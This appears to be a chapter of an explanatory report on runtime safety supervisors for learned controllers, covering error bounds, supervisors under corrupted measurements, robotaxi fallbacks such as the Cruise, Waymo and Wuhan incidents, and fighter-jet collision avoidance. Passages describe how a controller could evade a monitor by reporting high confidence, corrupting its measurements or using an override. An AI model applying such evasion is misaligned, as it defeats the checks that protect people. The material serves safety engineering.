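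Over a whole journey, the probability of breaking a safety limit is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range. Each ε is the chance that the supervisor computes the set incorrectly at one step, and η is the chance that the backup or the proof behind it fails. A fixed calculation like the one for the car makes every ε zero. If Γ is then one in 1,000 and η is one in 10,000, the bound for the journey is 0.0011. In ordinary Simplex, where the supervisor knows the state exactly, only η remains.

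The bound does not depend on the primary controller, so the guarantee still holds if engineers replace that controller, even mid-journey or with an adversarial one. A worse controller only makes the backup take over more often.

This depends on conditions that are easy to break. As with Simplex, the primary controller must have no other route to the actuators. It must also be unable to influence whether the check is applied. If the supervisor waived the check whenever the controller reported high confidence, a bad controller could avoid it by always reporting high confidence. The estimated range must also contain the true state at the stated rate whichever controller is driving, which is demanding for learned perception. Engineers might measure the camera network's errors during gentle driving and then install a controller that corners faster and blurs the images. Wan and colleagues warn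 that calibrating a range on one controller's behaviour is not by itself enough for the theorem to apply.

The supervisor can also miscalculate the combined risk of error. If a machine has 13 state variables, each with its own 95 per cent range, and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain the true values at once only 51 per cent of the time. Small risks add up over time. With five checks a second, a one-in-a-million risk at each check allows a total risk of up to 1.8 per cent in an hour.

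### When two situations look alike

A wide range of possible states leaves few permitted commands, and the measurements limit how narrow the range can be. Imagine the same car in fog. Either the road is clear, or a lorry is parked 36 metres ahead. Holding speed until the next check is safe on the clear road but not with the lorry there, since it requires 37.3 metres. Wan and colleagues prove that any supervisor in such a position must satisfy

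ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the chance that the supervisor permits something unsafe when the lorry is there, and β is the chance that it does not let the car hold its speed when the road is clear. δ measures how well the sensor measurements distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if the measurements are statistically identical in both and 1 if they never overlap. If δ is small, at least one of the two errors must be common.

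Suppose that when the lorry is there, the supervisor permits holding speed at most 1 per cent of the time. Its decision depends only on the measurements, so on a clear road it can permit this at most 1 per cent plus δ of the time. It has to refuse the rest of the time.

| How well the sensors separate the situations (δ) | Least possible rate of needless refusals, if ᾱ is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
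| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.98 | 1% |

No algorithm, hand-written or learned, can improve on these figures. The same limit applies to the pedestrian and the statue. If a laser scanner is the only verified sensor and the two produce almost the same readings, a supervisor that reliably stops for pedestrians will also stop for nearly every statue.

A better sensor, such as a radar that works in fog, can help. The car can also be safe without finding out whether the lorry is there. It could brake, which in this example is safe either way. On a closed track, designers could make sure in advance that there are no lorries. If no command is safe in every possible situation, the supervisor has to hand over to the backup.

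### Corrupted measurements

Engineers can estimate Γ for sensor noise but not for a deliberate attack, which has no measurable rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows when a supervisor can still apply its switching rule if an attacker controls some of its measurements.

In a mobile phone network, a learned controller moves traffic between cells, the areas that individual antennas serve, and a verified fallback should take over before any cell overloads. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own, and others from counters inside the base stations, which a phone can't falsify. Cryptography can confirm which phone sent a report, but not that the report is true.

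If two thermometers disagree and one of them may be corrupt, you can't tell which is right. With a third, the two that agree give the correct temperature. So to tolerate one corrupt measurement, a supervisor needs enough information left after any two are removed. Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for a monitor that leaves the learned controller in charge until the system actually approaches its limits. Without noise or delay, this monitor can guarantee safety against *q* corrupt measurements if and only if the measurements left after removing any 2*q* still determine the safety-relevant state. The "only if" part also assumes that the learned controller can push the system into the dangerous states that the monitor can't detect.

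The monitor can combine measurements over time, because traffic that leaves one cell enters neighbouring cells. It also only has to estimate the quantities that affect safety. In a model with six cells in a ring, six phone-based measurements and two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt measurement if safety depended on every cell, two if it depended on one particular cell, and three if the safety limit applied to the total load. Across 32 simulated networks, stating the limit as a total increased the number of corrupt measurements the monitor could tolerate in 78 per cent of cases, but never in networks where the cells formed a one-way chain.

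Adding a third trusted counter made a much larger difference. The three counters were enough to determine the state by themselves, so the monitor could withstand the corruption of all six phone-based measurements. Designers can therefore aim for enough trusted counters to determine the state, although their placement also matters. In this ring, two neighbouring counters worked better than two on opposite sides, but Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a general rule.

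A monitor is most vulnerable when it has no trusted measurements. One proposal for supervising several learned controllers gives each a trust score based on how well its reports agree with what the others predict. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can't tolerate even one corrupt measurement if it relies only on those reports. In a simulation, a score of this kind exposed a controller that was wrong, but not a set of honest controllers all using corrupted data.

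Engineers can also overestimate how much corruption a system will withstand. When Al-Eryani estimated the six-cell model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14 per cent raised the calculated number of tolerable corrupt measurements from one to three. The error made some states look distinguishable when the real measurements could not separate them. Ignoring differences too small to tell from noise restored the correct answer. The model is linear, and most of the figures come from this one small ring, so Al-Eryani presents the mechanisms, not the numbers, as the general finding.

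If too few trustworthy measurements remain, the supervisor can still protect the system by giving up performance. It checks every state that fits the measurements, allowing for possible corruption, and switches to the fallback if any is too close to the limit. Wan and colleagues build the same caution into their permitted set. In one simulated attack, a monitor that relied on a single wrong estimate never switched, and the network overloaded. A monitor that checked all the possible states switched at step 13 and kept the load below 60 per cent of the limit. A monitor that switched as soon as the measurements became ambiguous stopped using the learned controller at step 5.

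With the cautious monitor, an attacker can't cause an overload, but can still force the switch to the fallback. This makes service less efficient in a phone network, but in a car whose only fallback is to brake, it would let the attacker stop the car in a motorway lane.

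## What should the system do once the supervisor steps in?

In most of the examples so far, the backup controller brakes until the car stops, because a stationary car can't hit a wall. But a lorry can still hit it from behind, so "stationary and not touching anything" is a good definition of a safe state only if nothing else is moving towards the car.

The danger of stopping depends on the traffic. Suppose drivers take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at 6 metres per second squared. A city driver travelling at 13 metres per second needs about 34 metres to stop, while a motorway driver travelling at 30 metres per second needs 120 metres. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, the city driver stops easily, but the motorway driver hits it at about 22 metres per second. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues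 (2018) name the fast lane of a motorway and a tunnel as places where simply stopping could be very risky.

A warehouse robot can stop almost anywhere because people can walk around it, but an artificial pancreas can switch off its pump only temporarily because its user will need insulin again.

### The ladder of fallbacks

In automated driving, a fallback aims to bring a vehicle that cannot continue its trip to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. The car can keep driving with reduced ability until it finds a good place to stop, pull over at once, or stop in its lane. It can also ask a remote human for help. Each option depends on different functions still working.

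| Fallback | What must still work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability | Enough sensing for the slower speed, steering, brakes, and a correct estimate of what the car has lost | The car slows down for a hazard that it should not enter at any speed |
| Pull over | Steering, motor and brakes, a view to the side and behind, the car's position to within a lane, and a free place to stop | The car moves when it should have stayed still |
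| Stop in lane | Brakes and warning lights | Other traffic hits the car, or it blocks the road |
| Ask a remote human | Cameras, a network connection, a member of staff who is free, and a safe way to wait | Nobody answers |

The supervisor has to monitor other parts of the system as well as the primary controller. Before it makes a vehicle pull over, for example, it has to check whether the side-facing sensors still work.

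Continuing at a lower speed is often sensible. Törngren and colleagues give the example of low sun on the cameras, which calls for more cautious driving for a short time. But slowing down does not help with every hazard. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an incident in April 2026. An empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not drive through. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, whose software might let them slow down and then drive into the water anyway (NHTSA, 2026).

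Remote help is usually advice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that when a Waymo car can't determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote operator, who suggests the safest action but leaves the car in control. Advice tolerates a slow connection better than remote steering would, since a car at 13 metres per second travels 6.5 metres during a half-second delay.

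However, the car still has to do something while it waits. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that what it does determines how automated it is. Under SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere would not qualify.

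### Moving when the car should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too, which Cruise describes as unavoidable. It stopped, but then started to pull over with her still beneath it, as Fortune (2024) reported. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

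Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car's software had classified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and tried to move it there.

The sensors had no faults, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Fox Business reported that Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

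Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor scrape, because it clears the road. The car carried out the manoeuvre but had chosen it on the basis of a wrong classification. A designer can reduce this risk by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under or against the car, *H* the harm of moving in that case, and *C* the harm of staying in the lane. Moving is better only if

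*pH* < *C*.

If dragging a person is 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when *p* is below one in 1,000. Cruise's car had correctly tracked the pedestrian before the other driver hit her. If a tracked pedestrian disappears near the car at the moment of an impact, *p* is far above that threshold, no matter which side the impact seems to have come from.

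In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over another stop that ended too early, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but that something then briefly hid the officer. Simplex designers set a strict condition for returning control mainly to prevent rapid switching. A stopped car has a more basic need for one, because losing sight of the officer, or of a pedestrian, is not evidence that the reason for stopping has gone.

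California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm found no proof of intent to deceive. Cruise stopped all its driving nationwide and recalled its software in November.

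### Too many cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car sent a remote operator a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

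Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the 7,000 crossings can't be turned into a success rate. A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can arise. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once per 20 minutes of driving, and 50 operators need half a minute per request. The operators can answer 100 requests a minute and receive about 50, so few cars have to wait. In a power cut, each car asks four times as often, once per five minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 100 a minute, so the backlog grows until about 500 cars are driving and 500 are standing still, each for about five minutes at a time.

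In this example, doubling the operators would remove most of the delay, but the extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo instead chose to reduce the number of requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That makes the fleet less dependent on remote staff, but it also removes some human checks, so the cars must be able to cross dark junctions safely without them.

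Before Waymo published this account, several experts told Axios they suspected that the power cut had also interrupted mobile phone service, which the cars need to reach their operators. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog. Smith suggests that the cars may also have rejected the operators' advice, or that a poor system for ordering the requests may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately has no basis for choosing which cars to free first.

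San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were also blocking some emergency vehicles. Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the head of the city's emergency department complained that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance".

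California's new rules provide for emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car waiting for a remote operator may be unable to drive away, and so unable to obey an order to leave.

### A whole fleet stopping at once

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Some had stopped on elevated roads. The doors opened, but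 some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media said some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

Nobody has officially confirmed the cause in public. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" while the investigation continued. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the fix. The most specific explanation is unofficial and comes from *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This fits one passenger's account that a customer service agent blamed a network fault. The commentary also says that several drivers ran into stopped cars from behind.

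If the explanation is right, each car followed a rule that might have been acceptable for one car alone. Consider a fleet of 1,000 cars in which each stops in its lane once in 10,000 hours. If the stops are independent, one car somewhere in the fleet stops about every ten hours, and a small recovery team can deal with it. If every stop instead results from the failure of one shared server, all 1,000 cars stop together about once every 14 months. Both fleets have the same failure rate per car, so a safety case that reports only this rate would not show the difference.

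The way to get help can also depend on whatever has failed, or become overloaded at the same time. One passenger got through on the car's emergency button within seconds. Another said that the system repeatedly cut off such calls and that reaching customer service took more than 20 phone calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

A car that can pull over without a cloud connection would avoid most of this. A draft Chinese national standard would require automated cars to handle a lost connection locally instead of leaving the problem to remote staff. Meanwhile, China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months. Permits were available again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August.

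### When no fallback starts

Stopping too readily caused the trouble in Wuhan, but on American freeways Waymo's cars kept driving where they should not have been.

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

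According to the recall report, the software could fail to recognise the construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A supervisor that checks only for obstacles could miss both failures, because a closed lane may be the emptiest part of the road. Perception Simplex, with its laser scanner, would detect a cone directly ahead, but it would not recognise that a row of cones marks a closed lane if the gaps were wide enough to drive through. The fallback won't start if nothing in the car identifies the situation as dangerous.

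Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered these zones. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".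 Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three came after a 6 November software update that was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

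According to Waymo, none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, but that is a small sample. Even if one such incident in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. The possible victims include people working on foot.

In effect, the regulator and the company acted as a supervisor outside the car, with incident reports as the monitor and withdrawal from freeways as the backup. This arrangement does not require the car to recognise a closed lane, and it works even when every system on board has missed the danger. But it is slow, so it can prevent the next incident but can't rescue a car that is already in a closed lane. The DMV acted six days after the incident on Route 101, and in that time three more cars entered closed lanes.

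Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving because incidents had continued despite earlier corrective actions. The department will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

### The case for stopping anyway

Stopping remains attractive because few parts of the system have to work. A car travelling at 13 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 14 metres. If it drives on for ten seconds to look for a space at the kerb, it covers 130 metres with whatever fault made the supervisor intervene. Engineers can also verify a braking system much more easily than a system that changes lanes in traffic. If the Cruise car had stayed where it first stopped, it would not have dragged the woman.

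Pulling over is risky while the car is moving, but a car stopped in its lane is at risk for as long as it stays there. Suppose pulling over with a damaged sensor carries a one-in-1,000 risk of a collision, and each minute stopped in the lane carries a one-in-10,000 risk. Stopping in the lane is at least as safe if someone moves the car within ten minutes, but over 100 minutes the risk is about one in 100, ten times that of pulling over. The case for stopping in the lane therefore depends on how soon someone can move the car, which is likely to take longest when many cars stop at once.

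Supporters of robotaxis can also point to their overall record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to the company, its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo says they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers in similar conditions, 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. If these figures are even roughly right, a city that banned the cars because they sometimes block a junction might end up with more injuries.

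Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles driven by earlier versions are weak evidence about the current one. He also thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand, not just somewhat safer. This second point is about what the public should accept, and does not show that the numbers are wrong.

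The crash rates are also a poor measure of fallbacks. They leave out cars that delay an ambulance without hitting anything. An average over all roads can hide a problem on one type of road, such as a freeway with construction workers on it. The rates describe the cars together with their remote operators. They fit the idea that stopping when in doubt prevents crashes, but we can't tell from them how many it prevents, because Waymo has no comparable fleet that keeps driving when in doubt.

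Frequent stops also have drawbacks, which depend on the supervisor's false alarm rate. Törngren and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman and others, who suggest that sacrificing availability for safety might be the first step in getting automated vehicles to market. This is reasonable for a few dozen cars on quiet streets, but with a thousand cars in one city, the stops become a hazard for other people.

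### Staying able to drive after a failure

The alternative is fail-operational design, which lets the car drive to a safe place after a part has failed. In an ordinary car, the driver can still steer and brake if the electronics fail. A driverless car needs a second way to do both, a second computer, a second power supply and enough sensors to find the edge of the road when some have failed.

A car's backup only has to work for a short time, which gives cars an advantage over aircraft. Suppose a car's main computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and an equally reliable spare needs two minutes to bring the car to a safe place. The chance that the spare fails during those two minutes is one in 300,000, so the car would lose both computers about once in 3 billion hours. On an aircraft three hours from a runway, the same pair would be 90 times as likely to fail together.

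This calculation holds only if the two computers fail independently. If 1 per cent of the main computer's failures also disable the spare, for example because both overheat, the car loses both once in a million hours, which is 3,000 times as often as before. A more reliable spare would hardly change this rate. Separate wiring, cooling and power may therefore be a better use of money than a better computer. A spare computer can't make up for a burst tyre, so the backup also has to be able to control a damaged car.

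An identical spare would also repeat any mistake in the software, such as the Cruise car's wrong classification. If the second computer runs different software, the two may disagree, and the car needs a way to choose between them. A third system could break the tie, at further expense. Stopping whenever they disagree is cheaper but brings back the problem of stopping in traffic.

Törngren and colleagues instead propose two unequal channels. The main channel drives the car and, if it detects a critical error that it can still handle, performs the safety manoeuvre itself. If it can't, a simpler supervisor channel takes over. If the supervisor channel fails first, the car ends its trip while the main channel still works, so that the car never drives on without a backup. The supervisor only needs to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, so it should be cheaper and easier to verify than a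 full copy of the main channel.

A supervisor has to be more complex if it must drive the vehicle further after stepping in. If it only brakes, it doesn't need to know about lanes. To reach the hard shoulder from the fast lane, it has to detect vehicles in each lane it crosses, predict their movements and recognise whether the shoulder is free. The more of this it does, the more it resembles the primary controller and the harder it becomes to verify without relying on learned perception.

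Extra parts also break down. If two computers each fail once every 10,000 hours on average, one or the other fails every 5,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would then have two failures a day instead of one, and each would end a trip. The cars would stop in better places but more often, and the operator would pay for the second computer and the extra repairs.

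## What have supervisors achieved in tests and in service?

A robotaxi's fallback has to choose among several imperfect places to stop, and it can choose wrongly. Keeping a fighter aircraft from hitting the ground is an easier problem, because the right response is almost always to pull up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the student pilot over Arizona in 2016, performs this maneuver on F-16s and F-35s.

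Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground. The pilot may have passed out, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target.

### Acting at the last moment

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the aircraft on the map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the computer draws a profile of the highest points ahead and constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would touch the profile, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Some Simplex supervisors simulate their backup manoeuvre in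 the same way.

Triggering at a fixed altitude would be simpler, but it would work badly. An aircraft that dives at speed *v* and angle γ, and then pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity, loses a height of roughly

*v*²(1 − cos γ) / ((*n* − 1)*g*).

An aircraft pulling out of a dive at 250 metres per second and 5 g loses about 470 metres of height if the dive is 45 degrees, but only 6 metres if it is 5 degrees. A fixed trigger height sufficient for the steep dive would interrupt every low-level flight.

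The system also has to avoid acting too early. When test pilots flew at the ground from many angles, the developers found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The system therefore acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is 44 to 141 metres of spare height in the 45-degree dive. A pilot in control of the aircraft would normally have pulled up by then, so the recovery is rarely unnecessary.

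Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the F-16 had earlier received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) addresses this with two conditions. The recovery path must descend to a set buffer above the terrain, so that the system does not act too soon, but it must not go below that buffer.

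Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it makes sense to rank it last. A system that throws a healthy aircraft out of control is worse than none, and pilots may switch off a system that interferes with their flying, which would leave it unable to prevent collisions.

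Pilots see converging arrows on their display and hear a warning before the system acts, and they can override or disable it. They can also help it recover the aircraft. One rescued pilot pulled 7 g and recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone. The override breaks the rule that a primary controller should not be able to bypass its supervisor. This exception is reasonable for a pilot, who may know that the map or position data is wrong, and an unconscious pilot can't use the override. But a disoriented pilot could, and a learned component with the same override could defeat the supervisor entirely.

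### Rescues and crashes

The developers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system finished testing in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and by May 2016 it had saved four lives. Lockheed Martin (2019) counted eight pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest rescue in July 2020, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* raises the count to 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the most recent count on 2 December, citing the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli unit, who said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

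The system therefore saved 11 pilots in its first six years and only about two in the next six. Pilots may have got into trouble less often, or the public count may be out of date. The count includes only F-16 rescues, although F-35s have had the system since 2019.

Several F-16s that crashed after 2014 did not have the collision avoidance system. Two pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, while the Air Force was still installing it. Older F-16s had to wait longer because their analogue flight computers had no software to update. Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026. Its air force planned to start installing the system that summer and finish before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

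An older ground-collision warning device can fail in the kind of dive it was designed for, as a crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows. The pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and dived into a forest, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021). The aircraft had no Auto GCAS, only a function that warns the pilot when there is just enough height left for a 4 g pull-up. That function measures height with a radar on the aircraft's belly, which can't track the ground when the aircraft is in an extreme attitude. The investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no warning.

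A stored map would not have had this weakness, but Auto GCAS might still have had trouble. The aircraft had lost its satellite signal, and the pilot was realigning its motion sensors in flight. Auto GCAS uses both to locate the aircraft on the map. Another F-16 crashed in South Korea in December 2023 after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather, as Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports. Such a failure can disorient the pilot and disable the supervisor at the same time.

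### What accident statistics can show

The Air Force nearly missed the benefits of the system because of poor statistics. According to Shapiro, an early version worked in the 1990s, but the service halted the programme because of accident data. When Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the data in 2003, he found accident counts without the number of hours flown. After adding the hours, he saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

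Comparing accidents before and after 2014 also requires data on flying hours, and even then chance has a large effect. A fleet that used to lose two aircraft a year to ground collisions would go two years without a loss by luck only about 2 per cent of the time, but a fleet that used to lose one every two years would do so 37 per cent of the time. A fall in the rate could also come from better training, different missions or the retirement of older aircraft.

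Even the share of losses caused by ground collisions is uncertain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses to them, while another account from the same Air Force laboratory attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to them. A system that prevented every ground collision would therefore cut total losses by about a quarter or about half, depending on the figure. Comparing F-16s with and without the system over the same years would remove some of these problems, but it would still mix the system's effect with differences between the units that fly newer and older aircraft.

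Counting rescues is more direct, because flight recordings show the aircraft heading for the ground and the system pulling it up. Someone still has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered unaided, and the count leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes of aircraft that had the system. The count fits fairly well with a forecast from about 2016, when the Air Force used historical accident rates to predict that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. If the Air Force were crediting the system with many rescues that pilots didn't need, the count would probably be well above the forecast by now.

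The Air Force Research Laboratory states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. A dozen rescues are consistent with that figure but too few to confirm it so precisely.

### A human primary controller

A trained pilot was the primary controller in all these rescues, so they provide little evidence of how well the system would supervise a learned controller. Pilots rarely need it. If the roughly 600 American F-16s that had the system by 2016 each fly 200 hours a year, one rescue a year is one per 120,000 flight hours. A supervisor that catches 98 per cent of such emergencies would then fail to prevent a crash about once every 6 million hours. If a neural network flew into the same kind of danger once every 100 hours, the same supervisor would fail to prevent a crash once every 5,000 hours.

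The timing also relies on human caution. The supervisor can wait until the last second before recovery becomes impossible without disrupting normal flying, because pilots avoid getting that close to the limit. A network trained to maximise its score in simulated combat might go there routinely, so the supervisor would keep interrupting manoeuvres that the network could have completed. A pilot's fainting also leaves the supervisor's terrain map intact, whereas an error in the map or satellite signal could mislead both the supervisor and a network that navigates with the same data.

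### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter on it during five flights in September 2024. As in Backup CBF, the filter gets its margin *h* by simulating a backup manoeuvre, here a level turn of 180 degrees. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

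*u* = (1 − λ)*u*<sub>pilot</sub> + λ*u*<sub>backup</sub>, where λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>.

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If *h* is in seconds and β is 1 per second, the pilot's command has a weight of 86 per cent with two seconds of margin and 39 per cent with half a second. Most barrier filters solve an optimisation problem at each step, and versions that simulate a backup also calculate how the result changes with the aircraft's state. The mixing rule requires neither calculation, which makes it practical for an aircraft model with eight variables.

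The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above that range and then descend below it. In another, it limited the force on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured force went past these limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond to commands. Such overshoot is impossible in the simplified model behind the filter.

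Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The overshoot did no harm, since F-16 pilots sometimes turn at nearly 9 g, but a filter enforcing a critical limit would need a margin for overshoot. The altitude floor was far above the ground, so a mistake there would have done little harm. The filter is meant to supervise AI pilots too, but a human flew the aircraft in every test.

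DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in April 2024 that AI software had already flown the same aircraft on 21 test flights since December 2022, and had fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. This is good evidence about the AI's flying but weaker evidence about the supervision, because the dogfights did not test whether a safety pilot would take over in time. It also doesn't show how often the aircraft's automatic limits intervened.

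### Learned controllers on the ground

In the taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace, described earlier, the supervisor had to slow or stop the aircraft when the network steered badly. Singletary and colleagues list neural-network taxiing among the successes of runtime assurance. But the demonstration team had provoked the errors on purpose, so the number of interventions can't be used to estimate how often a properly trained network would need them. The test showed that the supervisor could recognise this kind of error and respond to it on a real aircraft, at a speed where stopping is safe.

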